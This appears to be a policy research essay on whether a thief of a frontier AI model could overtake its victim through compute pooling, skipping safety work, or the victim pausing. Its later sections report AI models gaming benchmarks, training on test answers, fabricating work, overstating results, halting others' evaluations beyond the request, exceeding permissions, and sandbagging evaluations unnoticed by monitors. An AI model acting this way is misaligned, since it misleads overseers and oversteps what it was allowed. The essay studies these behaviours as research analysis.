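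The monitoring is part of a plan to link data centres across the country. Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* reports that ten provincial-level regions had joined the platform by August 2025. A top-level decision in April 2026 made the network one of six national infrastructure priorities, alongside water and electricity. Xinhua reported in September that the platform, meant to "centrally pool" the nation's compute, was still connecting platforms across all 31 provincial-level regions. In October, new guidelines from the central authorities called for building the network, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

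*A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the planned national grid of data centres will cost $295 billion and rely mostly on Chinese chips. According to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026), the state doubled a research cluster in Zhengzhou to 60,000 domestic AI chips in April, about ten weeks after the cluster began trial operation.

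The network is meant to serve many users rather than a single large project. It is a marketplace where more than 10,000 companies can find compute from over 200 providers. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes a decades-long effort to make compute as easy to use as electricity. China's planning agency says market forces will play the decisive role, according to *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026). In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer attributes the policy to American export controls, which have pushed China to get more out of the chips it has.

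*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the general approach "managed pluralism", in which the state builds infrastructure and many companies compete on it. If the government decided to pool compute instead, the network would still be useful, because the government would know where most of the chips were and have software for sending jobs to them. But it would have to remove the marketplace's existing customers, and it would still lack a site for the largest training runs.

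### Whether China's leaders want this race

Kyle Chan told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI) (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Chan says they want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other industries, and are particularly interested in robots. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but most of the industry focuses on making models cheap and getting people to use them. The October guidelines fit this description, since they present the computing network as a way to help the wider economy.

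The testimony is good evidence that China is not secretly most of the way to a national project, but weaker evidence about what its leaders would do after a theft. They chose their present strategy partly because, as Chan says, Chinese companies lack the compute and capital to compete on scale. They might reconsider if they had just obtained a working automated researcher and could see it speeding up research.

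Chan also describes a case in which they did mobilise. American controls prompted a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make chips without foreign help, in which Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers. The government can therefore organise companies around one goal when it thinks the need is great enough. But the programme has taken years and still hasn't made China self-sufficient in chips.

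DeepSeek is an obvious company to lead an AI project. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that it is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and depends on its standing as a national champion. The report also says Chinese developers define general AI as a system "smart enough to do human work". An automated researcher would come close to that, so the leaders might see why it mattered without adopting a new ambition.

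### The United States could pool too

If pooling helped the thief, the victim's government could pool far more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's best estimates. That is slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, including the chips it rents. The five leading American developers had 6.1 million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the five largest American cloud and technology companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100-equivalents.

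AI Futures Project assumed that China would pool almost all its compute by 2027. That already seems to overestimate how quickly China would do this, because 2026 is nearly over and the country's chips are still spread across its industry.

American compute has been concentrating without any government order. Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, moved chips from one developer to another. A victim with enough money could respond to a theft in the same way, but it would need the government to get chips from rivals that wanted to win the race themselves.

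### What American law allows

The law most people mention is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which *AI 2027* has the President use to move compute to one company. The real Act would make that difficult because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government can still issue "rated" contracts, which companies must fulfil ahead of other orders. It could perhaps use one to buy compute from Microsoft or Google for a national project, but it would have to pay, and it would not own the chips.

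It is unsettled how far the Defense Production Act applies to AI. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop limits on military use of its models, and gave the company three days to agree. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the Act's reach depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. According to Lawfare, by Friday of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which raised serious legal problems of its own.

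The episode suggests that an American government would be willing to use strong powers against an AI company, and that lawyers would contest them. If the thief's victim were a company that officials distrusted or blamed for poor security, they might give the country's chips to one of its rivals. That rival would not have the victim's newest model unless the government could make the victim share it.

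The Act's powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gave 30 September 2026 as the next expiry date for most of them. Agencies can't issue new rated contracts during a lapse, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A bill in Congress would extend the Act for five years, but it would also stop a president from controlling the general civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, or 18 months with an extension (US House of Representatives, 2026). That limit would probably still allow enough time for a race between automated researchers.

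Voluntary cooperation may be easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists a few sections of the act that never expire. One lets companies make agreements for national defence with some protection from competition law. If the government approved, two developers alarmed by a theft could use it to share compute without waiting for Congress.

A full national project would probably need new money and new laws. Aschenbrenner predicted one in 2024, and that November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misguiding AI policy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties already use an emergency law as a general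 tool for steering the economy. Shareholders in companies that had to give up their chips would presumably object more strongly.

### Who could pool faster

Nobody has tried to pool a country's AI chips, so any timetable is guesswork. The recent examples give some basis for one:

| Step | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Gather a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents for separate jobs | one to three months | one to three months, by contract |
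| Gather half of the country's AI chips | six months to a year | a year or more |
| Train one very large model on the pooled chips | a year or more | a few months, at existing sites |

China would probably be faster at the second step. It has a monitoring system, part-ownership of a likely leader and few courts that would block it. The United States would have to deal with lawsuits and some of the richest companies in the world, and its government might take weeks or months to learn of the theft.

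But the United States doesn't need to match every step China takes. OpenAI and Anthropic are each projected to have more chips than all of China at the end of 2026, so China would have to pool nearly all of its chips just to get close to either company. If that took a year, both companies would have another year to grow. Even if the American government took only the first step, by helping the victim rent a few hundred thousand more chips, China would need even more chips to catch up. Pooling would be much more dangerous to a victim that was slow to expand, or that the government had ordered to stop using its chips.

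## How much time a thief saves by skipping safety work

Skipping safety work requires no extra chips, so a thief could try it even with less compute than its victim. Aschenbrenner thought China might skip safety work, and gave this as one reason China could win a race in which both sides had equally good models.

Some safety work delays a model's release without slowing the developer's research. A developer that spends a month testing whether customers could use its new model to make a weapon can let its own researchers use the model in the meantime. A thief that skipped such tests could sell its AI sooner, but it wouldn't build a better model any sooner. To gain on the developer, it would have to skip work that slows research, such as checks before staff may use a new model, limits on what AI agents may do, and alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends. A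 thief that ran a stolen model without safeguards would also endanger everyone else, whether or not it got ahead.

### Tests that mostly delay customers

Anthropic's researchers often have a new model well before its customers do. According to the Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's staff began using an early version 42 days before the company announced a limited release to partners on 7 April.

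The wait for Mythos 5.2 was at least 47 days. METR (2026) recorded its observations of the model on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR had tested an early version, so Anthropic presumably spent part of that time improving the model rather than on safety work. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during testing.

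A victim working at five times the baseline speed, and already using the new model in its research, would make nearly eight baseline months of progress in 47 days. Holding back a release can even speed up research slightly, because it leaves more chips free for experiments.

A thief saves less time by skipping safety work if the developer it stole from had already trimmed its release tests. Developers do cut some safety work. *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), apparently a copy of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The article also says that leading companies have lowered their reporting standards. A missing report doesn't prove that anyone skipped the tests, and more companies have since written down their safety plans. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026)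 count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### Checks that delay research

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic held back from its own staff for a safety check. Before that, staff could use a new version as soon as it looked ready in tests run during training. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group, who ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

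A one-day wait sets research back by less than a day, because everyone can still use the previous model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 3 to 4 when it moves from Agent-2 to Agent-3. If OpenBrain had kept Agent-3 from its researchers for a day, it would have lost the difference, which is one day of progress at the baseline speed.

However, Anthropic found that a one-day check was too short to catch the model's most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model for long tasks. If a thorough check took a month, it would delay OpenBrain by one baseline month. A thief that was 10 baseline months behind would have to skip ten such checks to catch up. OpenAI has since introduced a similar check. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, but doesn't give its length.

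Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". If that means fewer than a thousand hours, it is at most about half a working year for one person. That excludes the years of research behind the tests and the work of fixing the problems they found. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use when customers use the model, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and has a parallel system for when its own staff use it.

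In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading developer uses 4% of its compute to monitor AI systems. A thief that moved that 4% to research, which already gets 83%, would be about 2% faster under the square-root rule, or 5% faster if speed rose in proportion to compute.

### Where the figure of 1% comes from

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, tried to estimate how much safety laws would slow American developers. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. These measures would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report any that could to the government.

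In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that safety tests would add at most 0.1% to the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6's training to cost. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a big company because it pays higher salaries. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He thinks the next round of laws, which might require outside audits and chips that report their location, could add another 1%.

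This is an estimate of what some proposed laws would cost, not of how much all safety work slows research. Companies do a lot of safety work that these laws don't require, including most of the alignment training. The figure also depends on the training run being very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Tests costing $25 million would be 0.6% of that, or 6% after the tenfold adjustment.

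Alexander supports such laws, and so has a reason to want the number to be low, but accepts that it could be ten times too low. Alexander also argues that the laws might help America in the race overall. For example, SB 53 makes companies report how they secure their weights, which could prevent a theft. People in China are debating whether their country can be careful without falling behind, so a Chinese thief might not skip as much safety work as Aschenbrenner feared.

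### How much a thief would have to save

Suppose, for illustration, that saving 1% of training costs made research 1% faster. A thief that skipped all of this work would complete 5.05 baseline months of research each month, while its victim completed 5. If the thief started 10 baseline months behind, it would gain 0.05 baseline months each month and catch up after 200 months, or more than 16 years.

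The table gives the time for larger savings, if the two sides are otherwise equally fast and the thief spends two months installing the stolen model:

| Extra speed from skipping safety work | Time until the thief draws level |
|---|---|
| 1% | 200 months |
| 6% | 33 months |
| 10% | 20 months |
| 17% | 12 months |
| 50% | four months |

These times don't depend on the victim's speed. A faster victim gets further ahead during the two-month installation, but a given percentage advantage also lets the thief gain more ground each month.

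To pass its victim within a year, then, the thief has to be slightly more than a sixth faster. If safety work only took up time, the victim would have to devote more than a seventh of its research time to it. If safety work took up compute instead, it would have to use about 27% of the victim's research compute, under the square-root rule. In either case, the thief would also have to be able to drop all of the safety work without making its own research worse.

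None of the published figures is close to this. Alexander concedes that several measures costing 10% each could change who wins a close race. If each cost slowed the work by the same percentage, two would be enough.

### Where a bigger saving could come from

Safety work could slow a developer much more as AI does more of the research, because people would become the slowest part of the process. Suppose an automated researcher takes nine hours to finish a piece of work and a person takes one hour to check it. Checking is 10% of the total time. If a better model did the same work in one hour, checking would be half of the total, and a thief that skipped it would be twice as fast as the developer. The thief would then make up a gap of 10 baseline months in two calendar months.

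The real delay is probably shorter, because a developer with thousands of automated researchers can keep its chips busy while one researcher waits for approval. It can also use AI to do most of the checking, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do when they monitor their agents. But important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, may have to wait for a person no matter how many automated researchers the developer has.

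Other limits can stop an agent altogether. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the company's controls on internal use, which include restricted computing environments, filters that block certain actions and reviews of code changes. Mythos Preview sometimes could not finish a job because its environment was too restrictive or the filter that had to approve its commands had broken down. A thief without these controls would avoid such interruptions. Anthropic could also reduce them by giving each agent the permissions its job requires.

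A careful developer might also turn down a more capable model because people couldn't follow its reasoning. OpenAI considers it a core goal to keep its models' written reasoning useful for monitoring, but found that GPT-6 Astra's was less useful for this than its predecessor's. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain accepts a weaker but more readable model and loses its lead. If a real developer faced such a choice, a thief willing to use the less readable model could become much faster than its victim. That is a far more plausible way to overtake a developer than skipping its tests, but it is still hypothetical.

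### What a victim does when its rival gets close

A victim that knows it has a close rival can cut its own safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

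A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Its own chance of success would then be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s × (1 − e) to it. The leader can be as safe as it likes until the runner-up would rather take the risk, which happens when the two are equal:

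s − Δ = s × (1 − e), so s = Δ/e

With enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a theft reduces the lead to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity would let the leader double its safety level to 0.2.

In this model, the leader always wins because it cuts safety just enough that cutting further isn't worthwhile for the runner-up. A theft that the victim knows about therefore makes the race much more dangerous without changing who finishes first. Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows either one's capability and two-thirds if both capabilities are known to both teams. With five teams that all know each other's capabilities,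 it rises to five-sixths.

A secret theft, which the model doesn't include, could change who wins. Suppose the victim thinks it leads by 0.5 and so chooses a safety level of 0.5, but a theft has cut its lead to 0.1. The thief can then win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its project would be more likely to end in disaster than in success, but at maximum enmity the thief loses nothing by trying, because it values the victim's success no more than a disaster.

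How well this describes a real race depends on how much faster a team can go by skipping safety work, because close rivals have reason to skip it only if doing so saves a lot of time. If skipping it made a thief 1% faster, the thief would gain about 0.12 months on its victim over a year. A two-month lead is 17 times as large, so the victim could keep all its precautions and still win. If skipping it made the thief 50% faster, the gain would be six months. A two-month lead is only a third of that, and at maximum enmity the victim would cut its safety to one-third.

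People may skip safety work anyway. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race. Each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Choosing the unsafe step more often raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players often chose the unsafe step even when the maximum was 90%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead.

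The last result is weaker than the paper's title implies. It came from an exploratory analysis, run after the planned ones had found nothing, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of that analysis. The game's rules set the 50% gain in speed, so it isn't an estimate of how much safety work slows a real developer. Still, it is plausible that a thief in second place would take risks that its victim would not, and that the victim would start taking them too if it noticed.

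Close rivals may also restrain each other if a disaster would hurt both. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share this risk. In the model, evenly matched firms can both pause when their AI is not too far above the safe level, but they race when it is far above it.

### When safety work helps research

An automated researcher that cheats on its tests or reports false results wastes its developer's time and chips, and alignment training is partly an attempt to stop this. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this benefit and treats safety work only as something that slows a developer down.

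Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives several examples from research work. In a test of how much the model could speed up the training of a language model, it moved calculations out of the timed part of the program. In a forecasting test, it trained its forecasting model on the answers. It told a user who asked about a training run that the run had reached 100% of its target, because it had mistaken the target itself for the progress made. In early safety tests, it also made up steps it hadn't carried out and submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

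In another case, a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted that the typical time was about 7.58. The apparent 1.4% improvement was measurement noise. In a separate case, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop a single evaluation. Despite warnings to be careful, it also stopped all the similar evaluations that colleagues were running.

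False results can slow research far more than the tests that catch them. Suppose five of every 100 ideas work, and a developer spends half of its experiment compute on small tests of all 100 and half on large tests of those that pass. If its automated researcher also reports success for 5% of the ideas that don't work, nearly twice as many ideas go on to the large tests. The developer then gets about a third fewer real improvements from the same compute. Under the square-root rule, its research slows by about 18%, which would more than cancel the 17% advantage a thief needs to catch up within a year.

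Developers have made progress, at least on their own tests, in getting models to report their work honestly and stay within their permissions. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's June system card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of failed coding sessions 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards exceeded its permissions 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

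Some safety work directly increases how much research a model can do. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models and checked on it less often, partly because it was more reliable. OpenAI likewise advertises Astra's alignment as a reason to delegate more to it. A thief who skipped this work would lose some of the time saved if the model then needed constant checking.

Even the newest models still have problems. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In a biology research exercise, it cited papers barely related to the problem and overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work. An automated AI researcher with the same fault would fill its developer's experiment queue with ideas that others had already tried.

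### What a thief could safely drop

A thief could keep the safety work that makes the model a better researcher and drop the rest, such as tests for biological weapons, defences against malicious customers and long public reports. But most of the dropped work delays customers' access to the model, not research, so the thief would gain little speed. Safety training occasionally makes a model refuse a harmless research request, as Mythos Preview's testers noticed. A thief could try to remove that tendency, but the victim can already use versions with fewer restrictions internally.

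The stolen weights also include the effects of the victim's alignment training, so at first a careless thief might have a researcher just as honest as the victim's. But to overtake the victim, the thief needs to train a successor. If it rewarded the new model only for high scores, the model could learn to game the scoring, and the thief would have fewer people and tools than the victim to detect this.

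Until then, the thief has to rely on a model it didn't train. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behaviour during training, and in the 24-hour check it tried the model on a week of real requests from its own staff. A thief with only the weights would have no such records. It also couldn't be sure that the model was doing its best. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to deliberately underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. A thief might struggle to tell whether a model was holding back or had run out of good ideas.

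A prudent thief would therefore do some checks that its victim doesn't need. If the victim worked at speed 5 and these checks added a month to the installation, the thief would start 15 baseline months behind instead of 10. If skipping other safety work then made the thief a sixth faster than the victim, it would need 18 months to catch up instead of 12.

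## A victim that slows down

A thief that is slower than its victim can still overtake it if the victim slows down enough. The victim might stop because it no longer trusts its own model, or because a government orders it to. It might run short of money. It might also respond to the theft by restricting access to its research so tightly that its staff struggle to work.

### How a victim spends its lead

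While a victim is stopped, its lead shrinks at the thief's speed:

longest affordable pause = lead ÷ thief's speed

That gives four months for a victim 10 baseline months ahead of a thief at speed 2.5. If the victim only slows down, its lead lasts longer. The table shows how long it takes a thief to make up 10 baseline months on a victim that used to move at speed 5:

| Victim's speed after slowing down | Thief at speed 2.5 | Thief at speed 5 |
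|---|---|---|
| 0 | four months | two months |
| 1.25 | eight months | under three months |
| 2 | 20 months | just over three months |
| 2.5 | never | four months |
| 4 | never | ten months |
| 4.5 | never | 20 months |

The victim can halve its speed and still keep its lead over the slower thief. But a thief that matched the victim's full speed would eventually overtake it if the victim permanently slowed down by even 10%.

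A victim that stops long enough to be overtaken can still recover. If it stopped for six months, a thief at speed 2.5 would be five baseline months ahead when it restarted. Back at speed 5, the victim would catch up in another two months, or somewhat later if the thief's better model had sped up the thief's research.

A theft shortens the time the victim can pause without being overtaken, because it brings the rival closer and makes it faster. Suppose that before the theft the rival was 30 baseline months behind and moving at speed 1.5. The victim could have paused for 20 months. If the theft leaves the rival 10 baseline months behind and moving at speed 2.5, the victim can pause for only four. It loses 16 months that it could have spent on safety work, even if the thief never gets ahead.

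A victim that pauses work on better models can still use its automated researchers for safety research. If they speed up that research fivefold, a four-month pause produces as much of it as 20 months would without them. That may be optimistic, since the victim might have paused because it didn't trust its automated researchers.

The possible causes of a slowdown differ in how easily the victim can reverse them and in whether they slow the thief too:

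| Cause | Effect on the victim | Can the victim reverse it? | Does it slow the thief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause it chooses | Anything up to a full stop | Yes, at once | Only if the thief agrees to pause too |
| A legal order | Anything up to a full stop | Only if the government agrees | Only if the same law covers it |
| A financial crash | Fewer new chips | No | Perhaps, though a state could keep spending |
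| Tighter security | An interruption, then slower work | Partly | No |

### Pausing by choice

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release models beyond certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 drops that promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

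Anthropic still makes a narrower promise, which applies if it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that doubles the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach that level of capability. But OpenAI and Google are so close that it would have trouble finding clear evidence that neither would soon match it, so the promise probably doesn't oblige it to stop.

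A theft that Anthropic knew about could release it from this promise altogether. A secret theft would be worse, because Anthropic might pause, believing it had a safe lead, while the thief was catching up.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI that designs its own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the essay argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. But Anthropic also warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports.

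Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) stresses that Anthropic proposed a collective pause, which would need both the United States and China. The proposal found little support in government or industry, and Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days later. That is consistent with a company that will stop only if others do. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) rejects the reason for pausing, disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI.

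The idea gained support in July, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research internationally, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

American companies may find it hard to agree on a pause among themselves. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against a joint pause without the government's approval.

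### Pausing by law

Congress is considering three bills that could stop a developer from releasing a model. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None had become law by early December. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described a draft built largely around outside audits, so the proposals have become much tougher in six months.

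Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like the release tests developers already run, the requirement need not slow research much if staff can use the model before its release.

A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would matter far more. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require such limits. Three members of the House have published it as a discussion draft, following *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) on 19 November. If a regulator held the victim to twice the baseline speed, a thief at speed 2.5 would close a gap of 10 baseline months in 20 months. At a limit of three times the baseline, the same thief would never catch up. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, too late to affect a race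 in 2027.

Companies may also weaken any law that passes. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October would make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

A company that had paused voluntarily could restart the day it learned of a theft. A company paused by legal order would first have to persuade officials, though they would have good reason to agree if they believed a foreign rival was about to take the lead. The greater danger is that nobody knows about the theft, or that the government takes months to act on it. An American thief would gain less, because the same law would probably apply to it too.

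### Running out of money

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. A crash would mainly make it harder for a developer to pay for more chips and for those it rents. The developer would still have its model and the chips it already owns.

Suppose the thief has a quarter of the victim's research compute, so under the square-root rule its research speed is 2.5 and the victim's is 5. A crash then stops the victim's compute from growing, while a state keeps doubling the thief's every year. The thief would match the victim's speed after two years. If it had started 10 baseline months behind, it would need nearly four years in all to catch up, because it would fall much further behind during the first two.

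A crash that forced the victim to give up chips would act faster. If the victim lost half its research compute, it would slow to about speed 3.5, and a thief that stayed at speed 5 would make up 10 baseline months in about seven months. OpenAI is more exposed to a crash than Anthropic because investors cover more than half of OpenAI's costs, while Anthropic has a large cash reserve. A company short of money might also take most of the cut from research to protect service for its paying customers.

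Anthropic mentions another kind of shock in its June essay, a sudden fall in the supply of compute or electricity. This could slow both sides, but a thief with its own chip supply might suffer less.

### What tighter security costs

To prevent another theft, a victim might move its research onto isolated networks, require government clearances, and let fewer people see its methods. These measures would slow its own researchers, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much.

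The best evidence is from a fairly mild case, Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft, which the company says it introduced at "reasonable costs" (Anthropic, 2026). Its published plans for them included temporary access to weights, with a colleague approving each request. But ASL-3 doesn't cover employees whom a foreign state has recruited, so we can't infer much from its cost about defending against a determined state. Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

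*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and special forces operators. It warns that setting up and securing a national project "wouldn't be easy", which suggests a substantial burden, but it doesn't estimate how large.

For a rough estimate, suppose the move to an isolated network stops the victim's research for a month, and a third of its staff then leave or fail to get clearance. In Cotra's model, losing a third of its labour would slow the victim by about 18%, from speed 5 to 4.1. A thief at speed 5 that started 10 baseline months behind would catch up in about six and a half months. A thief at speed 2.5 would gain a little during the month's interruption and then fall further behind.

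The loss might be smaller than this if AI was doing most of the work, since automated researchers don't need clearances. It could also be larger. Anthropic says in its June essay that people are still much better than its models at choosing which problems to work on, so losing a few of the people who do this best could hurt more than losing many others.

Slower research may still be better than another theft. Take a victim at speed 5 that is 10 baseline months ahead of a thief at speed 2.5. The table shows its lead a year later:

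| What happens during the year | Victim's lead at the end |
|---|---|
| No new security and no second theft | 40 baseline months |
| Security that slows the victim by 20% and prevents a second theft | 28 baseline months |
| No new security, and a second theft late in the year | 10 baseline months |

The victim could slow down by as much as half and still be no worse off than if the thief had stolen from it again. This doesn't hold if the thief is as fast as the victim, because the thief would then overtake the victim during the slowdown.

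Good security could make a developer faster. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh points out that a company has less reason to push ahead if it expects thieves to take its models quickly. Marsh counts this speed-up as a drawback of better security, because it could intensify the race, and adds that secure data centres would make it harder for outsiders to see how far AI had advanced.

### Whether a pause gives the lead away

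People who oppose a unilateral pause have a good argument when the lead is short, because even a brief pause could erase it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of China's and could slow down by perhaps a few months without losing that lead. A theft would shorten the lead and leave them much less time to slow down.

Others answer that a larger lead would leave time for a pause. Marsh describes a plan to "burn the lead", in which the United States first gets at least a year ahead and then uses that time for automated research on making AI safe. Doubling the lead would allow a pause twice as long, if the thief's speed stays the same. But the country would have to race to get that lead, and Marsh thinks the race itself would be dangerous.

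The Institute for Progress proposes a more limited slowdown. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to safety work or new products. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. If this reduced the victim's speed from 5 to 3, a thief at speed 2.5 would keep falling behind, but a thief at speed 5 would close a gap of 10 baseline months in five months. The institute seems aware of this risk, since it wants policies that don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. It also recommends extending America's lead through chip controls and better protection of model weights.

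Astral Codex Ten points out that most people who want a complete pause want other countries to pause too. If both sides really stopped, the gap between them would stay the same, which would suit whichever side was ahead. Fudan University reports that one analyst wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market to protect its position.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the most detailed plan for a joint slowdown, which it calls Plan A. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, wants developing superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system of AI regulation the linchpin of the plan. Such a system answers the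 objection that China would carry on if America slowed down alone.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that under Plan A, countries would put new chips in data centres with foreign inspectors, and AI research there would be public. Other data centres could serve customers privately, but limits on the connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. The plan deliberately lets companies in several countries catch up with the victim, so that no single company or country controls the most powerful AI. A thief would also have little reason to steal research methods that everyone could read.

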